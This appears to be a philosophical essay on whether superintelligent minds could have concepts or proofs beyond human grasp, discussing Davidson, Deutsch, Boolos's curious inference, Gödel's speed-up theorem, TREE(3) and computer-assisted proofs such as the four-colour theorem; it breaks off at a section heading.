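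Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) applies a similar idea to machines. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the book, summarises its three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice. EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* defines it as at least as fast as a typical human mind but qualitatively much more intelligent. Bostrom's idea is weaker than McGinn's, because the work people can't do in practice might only need concepts that they could learn, but too slowly to use.

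The third premise is hard to dispute. Steven Pinker has pointed out that our ancestors didn't need a brain that could understand everything in order to survive, so we shouldn't expect natural selection to have produced one. The first premise is less secure. Boudry and colleagues suggest that other animals may be like adding machines and people like computers. An adding machine can only do arithmetic, but a computer, which also has a finite number of parts, can run any program that fits in its memory. So a finite mind needn't have a fixed list of things it can think about. But even a mind capable of infinitely many thoughts could be unable to think some things, just as the infinite set of even numbers doesn't include 3.

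The argument therefore makes it plausible that there are concepts no human can grasp, but doesn't establish it. The answer depends on whether human thought is general in roughly the way a computer is.

### Mathematics as strings of symbols

Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, uses a statistical argument from other species to conclude that humans almost certainly lack some of the abilities needed to understand all of physical reality. Every other species that has ever lived lacks some of these abilities, since none can understand even our science. By Laplace's rule of succession, if something has held in all n cases so far, the probability that it will hold in the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). With billions of species, this probability is very close to 1.

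Wolpert admits the calculation is crude. The rule applies only if we have no reason to think the next case is different. No other species can do long division, so the same calculation would imply that humans almost certainly can't either.

Wolpert's more interesting argument is about the form of mathematics, which, like human language, consists of finite strings of symbols from a finite alphabet. He doubts that we are lucky enough for this form to capture all of reality. An ant that could describe the world only in pheromone trails might also believe that those trails could describe everything.

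Cantor's argument about infinite decimals shows that finite strings can't describe every real number, however we read them. We can list all the strings, starting with the shortest and putting those of equal length in alphabetical order. If we fix a way of reading them so that each describes at most one real number, the numbers they describe also form a list, and Cantor's method gives us a real number that isn't on it.

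But a superintelligence that runs on a digital computer also works with finite strings, so this limit gives us no reason to expect it to have concepts that we can't form. People can also use finite strings to reason about infinite things, such as the infinitely long sentences that logicians study. Wolpert replies that we can only point at such things, and can't take them in directly. By that standard, it is unclear whether anyone has taken in the whole numbers, since nobody has gone through them all.

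Wolpert also wonders whether we might lack some concept as basic as that of a question. A single-celled paramecium can't answer our questions about physics, or even conceive of a question. He suggests that we may one day be able to ask our more intelligent successors, including AI systems, whether there are concepts like this that we can't conceive of. If they only answered "yes," we still wouldn't know what those concepts were.

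### Could we recognise concepts that we couldn't translate?

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argues that we can't make sense of a system of concepts completely different from ours. He assumes that having a system of concepts goes with having a language, and that people who speak different languages share a system if we can translate one language into the other. A completely different system would therefore need a language that we couldn't translate at all, and Davidson asks what reason we could have for calling it a language.

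One answer is that a language organises reality, or fits it. Davidson replies that organising a closet means arranging the separate things in it, so a language that organised the world would have to pick out things in the world. If it picked out the same things as ours, we could start translating it. He argues that saying the aliens' sentences fit reality only means that they are true, so the alien system would have to be "largely true but not translatable".

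Davidson thinks we can't make sense of this either, because we can't understand what it is for a foreign sentence to be true without relying on the idea of translation. He relies on a condition that Tarski set for any theory of truth. A theory of truth for German, stated in English, must imply that "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white, and must imply a similar statement for every other German sentence. In each case, the English after "if and only if" has to translate the German sentence.

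Davidson considers whether we could reach an alien language in stages, if we could translate Saturnian and Saturnians could translate Plutonian, but we could not translate Plutonian ourselves. He answers that we would first have to know that the Saturnians were translating. If they seemed to tell us they were, we would have to wonder whether we had understood their Saturnian.

Davidson also considers languages that we could translate only in part. Suppose a ketch sails past and your friend, who has good eyesight and a clear view, calls it a yawl. The two kinds of boat differ in where the second mast stands. You will probably decide that your friend uses the word "yawl" differently, not that they are wrong about the mast. He concludes that we can't interpret people unless we assume that they are right about most things. Where a difference remains, we don't have to treat it as a difference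 in concepts rather than beliefs.

Even if Davidson is right about a mind that shares nothing with us, a superintelligence could agree with us about snow and prime numbers and still have a few concepts that we lack. Davidson accepts that one language may have a word with no equivalent in another, and he thinks we can recognise such gaps as long as most of the rest translates. We could also have other evidence that the untranslated part meant something. If a system's private notation regularly led it to proofs of theorems that we could state, and Lean's kernel accepted the proofs, it would be hard to dismiss the notation as noise.

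Nagel's example suggests another reply to Davidson. If everyone had a permanent mental age of nine, someone could use Davidson's argument to conclude that it makes no sense to speak of truths that people can't express. That conclusion would seem to be wrong, since general relativity would still be true though no one could express it. Edward objects that Nagel only explains why it is natural to believe in such truths, and never answers Davidson's point about truth and translation. This objection is fair, but if Davidson's argument would mislead people with a mental age of nine, we need some reason to think it doesn't mislead us.

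Edward shows that Davidson can also accept that there are truths people can't understand. A child who knows how to play chess asks why a player has resigned, and the players say that there was a forced checkmate in four moves. They explain it on the board. The child knows every word in the explanation but can't follow it, and further tests show that this child will never be able to follow one so complicated. In the same way, superior beings might make true statements that we could translate into English but that no human could understand. So even if Davidson is right that we could translate whatever another mind says, we might not be able to understand it.

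### Are people universal explainers?

The physicist David Deutsch claims in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can explain anything that can be explained. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, quotes his reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality might be beyond our brains just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch argues that if we lack only speed and memory, computers can provide them, as pencil and paper already do. If we lack anything else, part of the world makes sense only to superhumans, and Deutsch thinks believing this is like believing in the supernatural.

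A theorem supports what he says about speed and memory. In 1936 Alan Turing described a universal machine, which can carry out the computations of any other Turing machine when given a description of it. A person with a pencil and enough paper can do whatever Turing's machine does. If a superintelligence is a program on an ordinary computer, someone with enough time and paper could therefore work through every step it takes.

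But carrying out steps is not the same as grasping what they are about. One commenter on Deutsch's argument uses the Ackermann function, which takes two whole numbers and follows three rules:

- A(0, n) = n + 1
- A(m, 0) = A(m − 1, 1), if m is at least 1
- A(m, n) = A(m − 1, A(m, n − 1)), if m and n are both at least 1

To work out A(2, 3), you apply the rules 44 times and get 9. You could do this perfectly without noticing that A(2, n) is always 2n + 3. Someone who knows this formula, and knows that it holds because raising n by 1 always adds 2, can say immediately that A(2, 1000) is 2003. The commenter's example is A(5, 5), which is far too large for any computer to write out. The commenter could probably calculate it with unlimited time and paper, but thinks this would have little to do with understanding the result.

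The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 by imagining someone who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following written rules for answering one string of Chinese characters with another. The answers make sense to Chinese speakers outside, but the person in the room doesn't understand them. That person still wouldn't know what the characters mean even if we said that the room as a whole understands Chinese, as we might say that a mathematician and a notebook together understand a calculation.

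Deutsch doesn't think that explaining is just computing, so Turing's theorem can't show that people are universal explainers. A universal computer also needs someone to give it a program, whereas people have to come up with explanations themselves. Deutsch believes that humans acquired this ability in a single jump and that there is no level above it. He could be right, but nobody has proved a corresponding theorem about explanation.

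A limit on human understanding doesn't have to be supernatural, either. There is presumably an ordinary biological reason why chimpanzees can't understand quantum theory. Deutsch would say that chimpanzees can't explain anything, so they aren't comparable to us. That answer is reasonable only if we already accept that the ability to explain is all or nothing.

In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, Wolfram accepts that computation is universal but still thinks larger brains might have concepts that ours lack. He argues that for many processes the only general way to find out what happens is to go through every step. Brains look for the exceptions, where a simpler description is enough, as 2n + 3 is for the Ackermann function A(2, n). Human languages have about 30,000 common words, and Wolfram suggests that a bigger brain might handle millions and so hold more of these simpler descriptions. He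 thinks the general theory of computation may let us discuss such minds meaningfully, though we could do so without having their concepts.

### Four dimensions without a picture

Boudry and colleagues distinguish representational access from imaginative access. We have representational access to something if we can develop an accurate theory of it, and imaginative access if we also find the theory intuitive. One of their examples is the tesseract, a four-dimensional cube. They think that McGinn and Chomsky often confuse failing to grasp an idea with only failing to picture it.

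The corners of a square can be written as (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the corners of a cube as lists of three numbers. A tesseract has a corner for each list of four numbers that are all 0 or 1, so it has 2⁴ = 16 corners. Two corners share an edge if they differ in exactly one place. Each corner is on four edges and each edge joins two corners, so there are 16 × 4/2 = 32 edges. For a square face, we choose two of the four places to vary, which we can do in six ways, and fix the other two in one of four ways. That makes 24 faces. Fixing one place at 0 or 1 and varying the other three gives eight cubes. Euler's formula has a four-dimensional version, V − E + F − C = 0, where V, E, F and C are the numbers of corners, edges, faces and solid pieces on the boundary. For the tesseract, 16 − 32 + 24 − 8 = 0.

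People can also understand facts about higher dimensions that look absurd from the pictures we can draw. If a square 4 units wide has a circle of radius 1 in each corner, neighbouring circles just touch, and a small circle of radius √2 − 1, or about 0.41, fits in the middle, touching all four. With eight balls in a cube, the middle ball has radius √3 − 1, or about 0.73. In n dimensions the radius is √n − 1. In four dimensions this is 1, so the middle ball is as big as the others. In ten dimensions it is about 2.16, but the sides of the box are only 2 units from the centre, so the middle ball sticks out of the box.

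Nobody can picture this, but the reason is quite simple. The distance from the centre of the box to the centre of a corner ball is √n, which grows with the number of dimensions, while the distance to the sides stays the same. A student who can explain this and use it to work out that the middle ball first reaches the sides in nine dimensions understands the result.

McGinn cites our deep bafflement about consciousness as part of his evidence that humans cannot understand it. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, object that being baffled doesn't show that we can never find the true theory. Quantum mechanics is also baffling, but physicists use it to make extremely accurate predictions. Boudry and colleagues add that intuition can improve. Experienced physicists often know roughly what the answer to a quantum mechanics problem will be before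 they calculate it.

Four-dimensional geometry is an easy case, though, because we can build it from ideas people already have. Someone who understands a list of three numbers can understand a list of four. Other concepts might not be reachable in such small steps, or might require more steps than a human could take.

### What tools and other people can add

Boudry and colleagues think it is a mistake to ask what a single brain can do without help. They imagine alien anthropologists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago and reported that humans would never understand curved space, because nothing in their surroundings had prepared them for it. Human brains haven't changed much since then, but we now understand curved space with the help of writing, mathematics and each other's work. Boudry and colleagues conclude that anyone who calls something a permanent mystery should have to show that no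 possible combination of tools would bring us closer to solving it. They expect that if there are limits, our progress will slow gradually as each step takes more effort than the last, rather than stop abruptly.

This is a good answer to McGinn, who claims to know that one particular problem is beyond us. It is less effective against the general argument that some concepts are closed to us, because one can make that argument without identifying them. The historical record is also one-sided, since we can list only the ideas that people eventually understood.

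Tools that help people think also differ from tools that do the thinking for them. Writing helps someone remember an argument, but they still have to follow it. A person paired with a superintelligence can trivially represent anything the superintelligence can, even if the person understands none of it.

Working together has a similar limitation. Probably no single scientist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, though Boudry and colleagues say that the scientific community does. This is plausible when people can divide the work into parts and someone understands each part. Children who can each see only two moves ahead might be able to verify a checkmate in four by dividing up the positions, without any of them seeing how the whole plan works.

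### Four meanings of "cannot grasp"

Saying that humans can't grasp a concept may mean that they could never represent it, whatever notation, teaching or tools they had. McGinn calls this closure. Wolpert's paramecium can't represent the concept of a question, and comparisons with other animals make it seem possible that humans have similar limits. But nobody can explain an example to us, because if we understood the explanation, the concept wouldn't be closed to us. Davidson's and Deutsch's arguments give some reason to doubt that such concepts exist, though neither rules them out.

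A weaker claim is that people could never discover the concept on their own, though they could learn it from someone else. AlphaProof's choice of ab + 1 is a small example, since it hadn't occurred to an expert but he could easily follow it. He might well have found it himself with more time, so it doesn't prove a permanent limit. If there are ideas that people could learn but could never discover, Deutsch is wrong that people are universal explainers, because a universal explainer must be able to create explanations as well as understand them.

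People may also be unable to hold an idea in mind all at once, even if they understand each part of it. Edward's chess-playing child has this difficulty. Good definitions can help, but we have no guarantee that every complicated idea has one that makes it manageable. It would be surprising if no other mind could take in more at once than we can, given how much people already differ in this respect. (A proof may also be too long for anyone to read even if all its concepts are familiar.)

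Finally, people might be able to learn the concept, but too slowly. Mathematicians often study for more than twenty years, counting school, before they can do research. If a concept needed 150 years of preparation, nobody could learn it in a normal lifetime, though longer lives or better teaching might change that. But someone who had to judge a superintelligence's argument this week would be no better off than if humans could never learn the concept.

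## Can a proof be out of human reach only because it is long?

A proof can use only familiar concepts and still be too long for anyone to read. Someone who read one symbol a second without stopping would get through about 2.5 billion symbols in 80 years. Clarke-Doane notes in *Mathematics and Metaphilosophy* that formal proofs of mainstream theorems are typically already too long for people to comprehend.

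*Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021) quotes Frege's warning that "the length of a proof ought not to be measured by the yard", because it is easy to make a proof look short by skipping steps. Logicians therefore compare formal proofs, which include every step, and usually count the symbols. The shortest formal proof of a theorem can be extremely long or quite short, depending on which ideas the proof is allowed to use.

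### What lemmas save

Imagine an endless row of dominoes, numbered from 0. We know only that domino 0 falls, and that if any domino falls, so does the next. We want to prove that domino 65,536 falls without using induction. The direct proof goes from each domino to the next, which takes 65,536 steps.

A lemma makes the proof much shorter. Call a number x *good* if, whenever a domino y falls, domino y + 2ˣ falls too. Then 0 is good, because 2⁰ = 1 and each falling domino knocks over the next. If x is good, so is x + 1, because two jumps of 2ˣ places make one jump of 2ˣ⁺¹. After sixteen steps we know that 16 is good. Domino 0 falls, so domino 2¹⁶ = 65,536 falls too.

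We can now repeat the trick, because good numbers behave like falling dominoes: 0 is good, and if x is good, so is x + 1. Call x *very good* if, whenever y is good, y + 2ˣ is good too. Four steps show that 4 is very good. Since 0 is good, 2⁴ = 16 is good, and so domino 65,536 falls. Each new layer of lemmas adds a few lines to the proof, but lets us reach exponentially further. With about n layers we can reach a tower of n 2s, which grows like this:

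| Number of 2s | Value of the tower |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2² = 4 |
| 3 | 2⁴ = 16 |
| 4 | 2¹⁶ = 65,536 |
| 5 | 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, which has 19,729 digits |
| 6 | a number with about 6 × 10¹⁹⁷²⁷ digits |

The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody could write out the last of these numbers.

Logicians call the use of a lemma a *cut*. In 1935 Gerhard Gentzen proved that we can remove the cuts from any proof in first-order logic, the standard logic in which "all" and "some" apply to individual things, such as numbers, not collections of them. The resulting proof is built only from parts of the statement it proves, so it can't introduce anything like "good" numbers. In 1979 Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently showed that removing cuts can lengthen a proof enormously.

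*The Lengths of Proofs* (Pudlak 1998) demonstrates this with a series of statements much like the one about dominoes. With lemmas, the length of the nth proof is at most a fixed polynomial in n, but without them the number of lines is at least an exponential tower of about n 2s. This is because a proof without lemmas has to use the step from each domino to the next. If it skipped the step from domino k to domino k + 1, everything it did use would still be true if the dominoes stopped falling at k, so it couldn't prove that a later one falls.

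Lemmas also create a problem for strict finitists who call 10¹⁰⁰ unreachable and answer Dummett's objection by saying that the contradiction takes 10¹⁰⁰ steps to derive. If they accept lemmas like the ones about dominoes, it takes only several hundred steps, because 10¹⁰⁰ is a sum of powers of 2 no larger than 2³³². A bigger number would be safer. Rohit Parikh studied theories of this kind in 1971, and Pudlak suggests a tower of 2¹⁰⁰ 2s. Calling that number unreachable is still inconsistent, but nobody could ever write out the contradiction.

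### Boolos's curious inference

In "A Curious Inference" (1987), the logician George Boolos gave an example in which first-order lemmas don't help enough. It has five premises, about a function f and a property D:

1. f(n, 1) = 2, for every n.
2. f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2, for every x.
3. f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x)), for every n and x.
4. 1 has D.
5. If x has D, so does x + 1.

The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has D.

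The function grows extremely fast. The first two premises make f(1, x) equal to 2x. The third then makes f(2, x) equal to 2ˣ, and f(3, x) equal to an exponential tower of x 2s. Next, f(4, 1) = 2, f(4, 2) = 4 and f(4, 3) = 65,536, so f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 2s, and f(5, 5) is vastly larger.

The direct way to derive the conclusion is to count up from 1 to f(5, 5), applying premise 5 each time. Boolos proved that any derivation in a standard first-order system has at least f(4, 4) symbols, as Ketland (2025) sets out in *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*. Boolos added that it would be physically impossible for "any actual or conceivable creature or device" to write one down.

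The first-order proof would be impossibly long even with lemmas. If we remove the lemmas from a proof, the number of symbols in the result is at most about a tower of 2s, with one 2 for each symbol of the original. The number f(5, 5) is also a tower of 2s, but the number of 2s in it is far greater than f(4, 4).

Yet the inference seems obviously valid, because D holds of 1 and of every number we get by repeatedly adding 1, and f(5, 5) is one of those numbers. To turn this into a proof, we need to express "every number we get by repeatedly adding 1". We can do that in second-order logic, where "all" and "some" can also apply to collections. A collection is *inductive* if it contains 1 and also contains x + 1 whenever it contains x. N is the collection of things that belong to every inductive collection.

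N is itself inductive, which is easy to check. By premises 4 and 5, the things that have D also form an inductive collection, so everything in N has D. We now only need to show that f(5, 5) is in N, and we can do this without calculating its value. Call n *safe* if f(n, x) is in N for every x in N.

- 1 is safe. We know that f(1, 1) = 2 is in N, and if f(1, x) is in N, so is f(1, x) + 2, which is f(1, x + 1). So the values of x for which f(1, x) is in N form an inductive collection, which must include all of N.
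- If n is safe, so is n + 1. Again f(n + 1, 1) = 2 is in N. If f(n + 1, x) is in N, then so is f(n, f(n + 1, x)), because n is safe, and by premise 3 this is f(n + 1, x + 1). So the values of x for which f(n + 1, x) is in N also form an inductive collection.
- The safe things therefore form an inductive collection, which includes all of N. Since 5 is in N, it is safe, so f(5, 5) is in N and has D.

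A fully formal version takes about a page. Ketland divided the argument into fourteen lemmas, and the proof assistant Isabelle verified them all.

The proof depends on being able to talk about collections, which we could also do in first-order logic if we added axioms about sets to Boolos's premises. But some mathematicians would have to reject this proof, because they consider definitions like that of N circular. The definition refers to every inductive collection, and N is one of them.

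Boolos took the example to show that people don't recognise valid arguments by anything like a standard first-order derivation. *Some more curious inferences* (Ketland, 2005) gives a more ordinary case. If there are 100 people in a room, and each lives in exactly one of the 99 houses on a street, at least two of them share a house. Most people find this obvious, but Ketland estimates that the shortest derivation that doesn't mention numbers, sets or functions probably has more than 10⁸ symbols.

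Ketland thinks Boolos's inference is a problem for philosophers who deny that numbers and sets exist. They believe the conclusion follows, but the only proof short enough to read refers to things they don't believe in. If they reply that sets are a useful fiction that gives the right answers, they would need some reason to trust the fiction, and in this case they can never check it against the direct derivation.

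Finding the right definition seems to be harder than using it. In *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022) gave the inference to several automated theorem provers, programs that search for proofs by fixed rules. None could prove it unaided. When people supplied a definition that amounts to "f(x, y) is in N", the programs came up with the necessary lemmas themselves, and one found a proof in a few milliseconds. According to *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026), such programs' methods for inventing lemmas of this kind are still far too weak in general.

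### Gödel's speed-up theorem

Gödel had announced a general result about such savings in 1936. First-order arithmetic is about whole numbers, second-order arithmetic is also about collections of them, third-order arithmetic also about collections of those collections, and so on. For any computable function g, however fast it grows, each system has infinitely many theorems whose shortest proofs in that system are longer than g(k), where k is the length of the theorem's shortest proof in the next system. For example, g(k) could be a tower of k 2s, or Boolos's f(k, k).

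Gödel measured the length of a proof in steps, not symbols, and never published a proof of the theorem. Other logicians proved versions that count symbols, or that count steps in restricted languages. Buss (1994), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*, gave the first publicly known proof of Gödel's own claim.

Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski published a short argument in 1971 for the case where proof length is counted in symbols. Let T be a consistent system with enough arithmetic and with axioms that a machine can recognise, and let A be a statement that T can't prove. Suppose there is a computable limit on how much adding A to T as an axiom shortens the proofs of T's theorems.

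1. Now add the negation of A to T instead, and call the result T′. It is consistent, because T can't prove A.
2. T′ proves a statement B exactly when T proves "A or B".
3. If A is an axiom, "A or B" follows from it immediately, so it has a proof not much longer than the statement itself.
4. So if T proves "A or B" at all, it has a proof whose length is below a limit that we can calculate.
5. A machine could therefore find out whether T′ proves B by checking every possible proof up to that limit.

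But by 1936 logicians had shown that no mechanical procedure can decide what a consistent system of this kind proves. So there is no computable limit on how long a theorem's shortest proof can be, relative to the length of the theorem. If there were, a machine could decide whether any statement is provable by checking every proof up to that limit.

Buss describes a more explicit example, like Gödel's sentence G with a number in it: "This sentence has no proof in T with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols." If T is consistent, the sentence is true. T can also prove it by checking that no string of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols is a proof of it, but this takes at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols. If we add the axiom that T is consistent, the argument that worked for G gives a short proof.

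Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's argument applies only when the stronger system proves something that the weaker one can't. But a new concept can sometimes shorten proofs a great deal even if it doesn't let us prove anything new about the original objects. Gödel–Bernays set theory adds "classes", which are collections that may be too big to be sets, to the standard theory, and it proves exactly the same statements about sets. Let N be a tower of n 2s, and consider the statement that standard set theory has no proof of a contradiction with N symbols or fewer. Pudlak explains that the length of the shortest proof of this statement is at most a polynomial in n with classes, but at least N raised to some fixed positive power without them.

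Such theorems exist, but Gödel's result gives us no reason to think anyone would care about them. Few people want to know whether a sentence about its own proofs is true. Pudlak wrote in 1998 that logicians could prove lower bounds on proof length only for artificial statements, or for natural ones in very weak systems. Showing that the four-colour theorem has no short proof in set theory, for example, seemed a very distant goal. Even if someone showed this, the theorem might still have a short proof once we added a reasonable axiom, such as that set theory is consistent.

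### Friedman's trees

Harvey Friedman has found more natural examples, which concern trees. A tree here is a finite collection of coloured dots joined by lines that branch out from a root. One tree fits inside another if we can match its dots with some of the other tree's dots so that the colours agree and the branches divide in corresponding places. Joseph Kruskal proved in 1960 that if all the trees in an infinite sequence take their colours from the same finite set, some tree fits inside a later one.

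Friedman turned this into a game. We write a sequence of trees, colouring their dots from a fixed number of colours. The first tree can have only one dot, the second at most two, and so on, and no tree may fit inside a later one. With one colour, the game ends after one tree, because a single dot fits inside any other tree. With two colours, the longest game has three trees: a red dot, then two green dots joined together, then one green dot. The length of the longest game with three colours is called TREE(3).

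There is a short proof that TREE(3) exists. At each turn we have only finitely many trees to choose from, so if there were games of every length, there would also be an infinite game. Kruskal's theorem rules out an infinite game. This argument relies on infinite sequences to reach a conclusion about finitely many finite trees. In principle, we could avoid infinite sequences by listing every possible game.

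Some proofs are far too long to write. In *273:Sigma01/optimal/size*, Friedman (2006) considers a formal system much stronger than Peano arithmetic and finds that, for any proof in it that TREE(3) exists, the number of symbols is at least an exponential tower of 1,000 2s. In *a very exciting claim 1*, Friedman (2006) credits a similar result for six colours to a 1985 article by Rick Smith. In *271:Clarification of Smith Article*, Friedman (2006) puts the length in a somewhat stronger system at no more than "a perfectly normal number like a trillion".

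The difficulty resembles that of proving the odd-number theorem without induction. The weaker system can prove that the game ends for each particular number of colours, but not that it ends for every number. (Kruskal's original theorem is also unprovable in Peano arithmetic, and Freund (2021) proves in *Unprovability in Mathematics* that this is true even for binary trees.) When the system proves that a computation stops, the length of the proof limits how long the computation could take. For every proof shorter than the tower, that limit is below TREE(3).

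A large number doesn't always require a long proof. In *24:Predicatively Unfeasible Integers*, Friedman (1998) mentions a puzzle about sequences of letters. Consider the blocks that run from position i to position 2i in a sequence. The letters of one block may not appear in order within a later block, even with gaps between them. With a two-letter alphabet, the longest such sequence has 11 letters. With three letters, it is incomprehensibly long, but the proof that it ends can easily be carried out in Peano arithmetic.

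Friedman was looking for statements with these properties, and nobody needed TREE(3) for anything else, although Kruskal proved his theorem for its own sake and the game is easy to explain. Mathematicians who accept Kruskal's theorem can prove in a few lines that TREE(3) exists. So TREE(3) is a good example of how much we would lose without the idea of an infinite sequence, but not of a theorem out of our reach.

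### What a stronger mind could shorten

Boolos's direct derivation would be as impossible for a superintelligence as for us. Its greater speed and memory would matter for proofs of moderate length. Reading the 17 million lines of the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis would take a person about 16 years, at ten seconds a line and eight hours a day.

A stronger mind might also find concepts that make long proofs short. The definition of N is easy to teach, but we already had an informal idea of counting up from 1. A superintelligence's definition might take people too long to learn, and then they couldn't follow the proof even if it were short enough to read.

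Short proofs can also be hard to find. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Gödel asked how long a machine would need to decide whether a statement has a proof with n symbols. If the time grew only in proportion to n or n², he wrote, the machine could replace mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions, except for the choice of axioms. Gödel thought such slow growth was quite possible. Buss argues that it isn't, because mathematics is inherently difficult for humans and machines, even when they work together. That premise is close to the question Gödel asked, and nobody has proved either answer.

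A stronger mind could also use new axioms to shorten proofs. People who already rely on set theory would probably accept the axiom that it is consistent. If they had no independent reason to accept an axiom, a short proof that used it would show them only that the theorem is true if the axiom is.

Whatever axioms we accept, some theorems will have no short proof. Suppose the axioms we accept form a single consistent system, and a machine can recognise them. If we could calculate, from the length of a theorem, a limit on the length of its shortest proof, a machine could decide whether any statement is a theorem by checking every proof up to that limit. No machine can decide this, so for any limit we could calculate this way, some theorems have only longer proofs. New definitions wouldn't change this, because we can always replace a defined term with its definition. A superintelligence might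 prove some of these theorems briefly from stronger axioms, or work through proofs that are too long for us.

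## Can we know a theorem whose proof nobody understands?

Computers have been working through proofs too long for people since at least 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof of the four-colour theorem. Nobody has checked their whole proof by hand, and later proofs of the theorem also rely on computers. Mathematicians still say they know the theorem is true, but philosophers disagree about what kind of knowledge this is and what it lacks.

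### Appel and Haken's proof

The theorem, which Kempe thought he had proved in 1879, is that four colours are enough for any flat map. Wilson (2016), in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, explains the strategy. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take one with as few regions as possible, so that every smaller map needs at most four. If a region of this map had three neighbours or fewer, we could shrink it to a point, colour the smaller map with four colours, and put the region back in a colour its neighbours don't have. The original map would then need only four colours, so it can't contain such a region.

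But Euler's formula implies that every map has a region with at most five neighbours. Suppose three regions meet at each corner, and count the area around the map as a region. Each border has two ends, and three borders meet at each corner, so 3V = 2E. Substituting this into V − E + F = 2 gives 2E = 6F − 12. Each border belongs to two regions, so the average region has 2E/F = 6 − 12/F borders, which is less than six.

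Kempe therefore only had to deal with regions that have four or five neighbours. His method works for four but not for five. Appel and Haken replaced the single region with five neighbours by a list of more than 1,800 larger groups of regions, called configurations, and showed that a smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of them. They also had to show that each configuration is reducible, meaning that no such map could contain it. To do this, they used a computer to go through the possible colourings of the ring of regions around each configuration. A ring of 14 regions has 199,291 essentially different colourings. Lipton (2009), in *the four color theorem*, puts the total computing time at over 1,200 hours.

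### Is knowledge from a computer empirical?

Philosophers call knowledge a priori if its justification doesn't depend on observation or experiment, and empirical if it does. Mathematical knowledge is the standard example of a priori knowledge. In 1979 Thomas Tymoczko argued that the four-colour theorem is an exception:

1. Mathematicians know that the theorem is true.
2. They know it from a proof that isn't surveyable, which means that no person can read and check it as a whole.
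3. They fill the gap with a computer's report, which is a good reason only if carefully written programs reliably produce true results.
4. The reliability of programs is an empirical matter, like the reliability of a telescope.
5. So mathematicians' knowledge of the theorem is partly empirical.

Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who trust a genius called Simon so much that they accept "Simon says" as a proof. He thought relying on a computer has the same form, although we have better evidence that computers are reliable.

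The idea that proofs must be surveyable comes from Wittgenstein. Enayat (2026) explains in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* that Wittgenstein meant people must be able to recognise a proof and tell whether someone has reproduced it, not that the proof must be short or easy. A surveyable proof can still be wrong, as Kempe's was.

Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980 that Tymoczko's reasoning would make much of ordinary mathematics empirical too. Suppose a proof uses the fact that 417 × 36 = 15,012. We have to assume that whoever did the multiplication used a sound method, followed it correctly and wrote down the answer they got. These assumptions about a person are no less empirical than assumptions about a computer. If Detlefsen and Luker are right, Appel and Haken's proof used far more calculation than earlier proofs but no new kind of evidence.

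Swart (1980) thought it reasonable to regard all mathematical truths as a priori, however people arrive at them. This doesn't quite answer Tymoczko, whose argument was about how mathematicians know the theorem. Someone could learn that 101 is prime from a reliable stranger, and their reason for believing it would be empirical.

Tyler Burge rejected the third premise in 1998. Duede and Davey, in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, explain his view with the example of memory. Halfway through a long proof, you remember proving a lemma this morning, so you use it without first testing your memory. Your proof doesn't include the premise "my memory is reliable". Burge thinks we are entitled to trust memory when we reason, unless we have reason to doubt it. He thinks Appel and Haken were entitled to trust their computer in the same way, because it did what they would have done,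 only faster. A thermometer is different, because it doesn't carry out anyone's reasoning.

One objection is that people test programs before relying on them. Duede and Davey reply that the tests show that the machine is carrying out our reasoning, and that the theorem follows from that reasoning, not from the tests. It also seems relevant that if a second run gave a different result, we would conclude that a machine had malfunctioned, not that the theorem had stopped being true. Secco and Pereira (2017) trace how Wittgenstein's distinction between proofs and experiments entered this debate.

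Burge and Tymoczko agree that we know the theorem, and that evidence of a computer malfunction could undermine this knowledge. They disagree about whether the computer's reliability is one of our reasons for believing the theorem or only something we may take for granted. Their disagreement doesn't seem to affect what a mathematician should do.

In practice, the human part of the proof was no more reliable than the computer's. Lipton notes that several details needed correcting, and one of the more serious mistakes was in the part that people had checked by hand. The computer scientist John McCarthy drew the opposite conclusion from Tymoczko's in a *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986). He wanted mathematicians to use the computer more, ideally in a single run of a program that people had proved correct, with a proof checker to confirm that proof of correctness. Georges Gonthier came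 close to this in 2005 by completing a formal proof of the whole theorem in the proof assistant Coq.

### A 200-terabyte proof

A more extreme case concerns Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 for which a² + b² = c². In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that you can colour every whole number from 1 to 7,824 red or blue so that no triple is all one colour, but that you can't do this for the numbers from 1 to 7,825. The first claim is easy to check, because they produced a colouring and anyone can go through the triples. To prove the second, they had to rule out all 2⁷⁸²⁵ colourings, which is more than 10²³⁵⁵. Their program eliminated enormous numbers of them at once, and the record of its steps takes up about 200 terabytes.

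According to Yu and Jia (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, rechecking this record takes about two days on a modern computing cluster. A person who read one character a second would need more than six million years. (A later proof about sums a + b = c takes up ten times as much space.)

Burge could treat this proof like the four-colour proof, since a patient person could take each step. But even someone who lived long enough to read this proof might not learn why the colouring becomes impossible at 7,825 rather than at some other number.

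### Opaque models and transparent checkers

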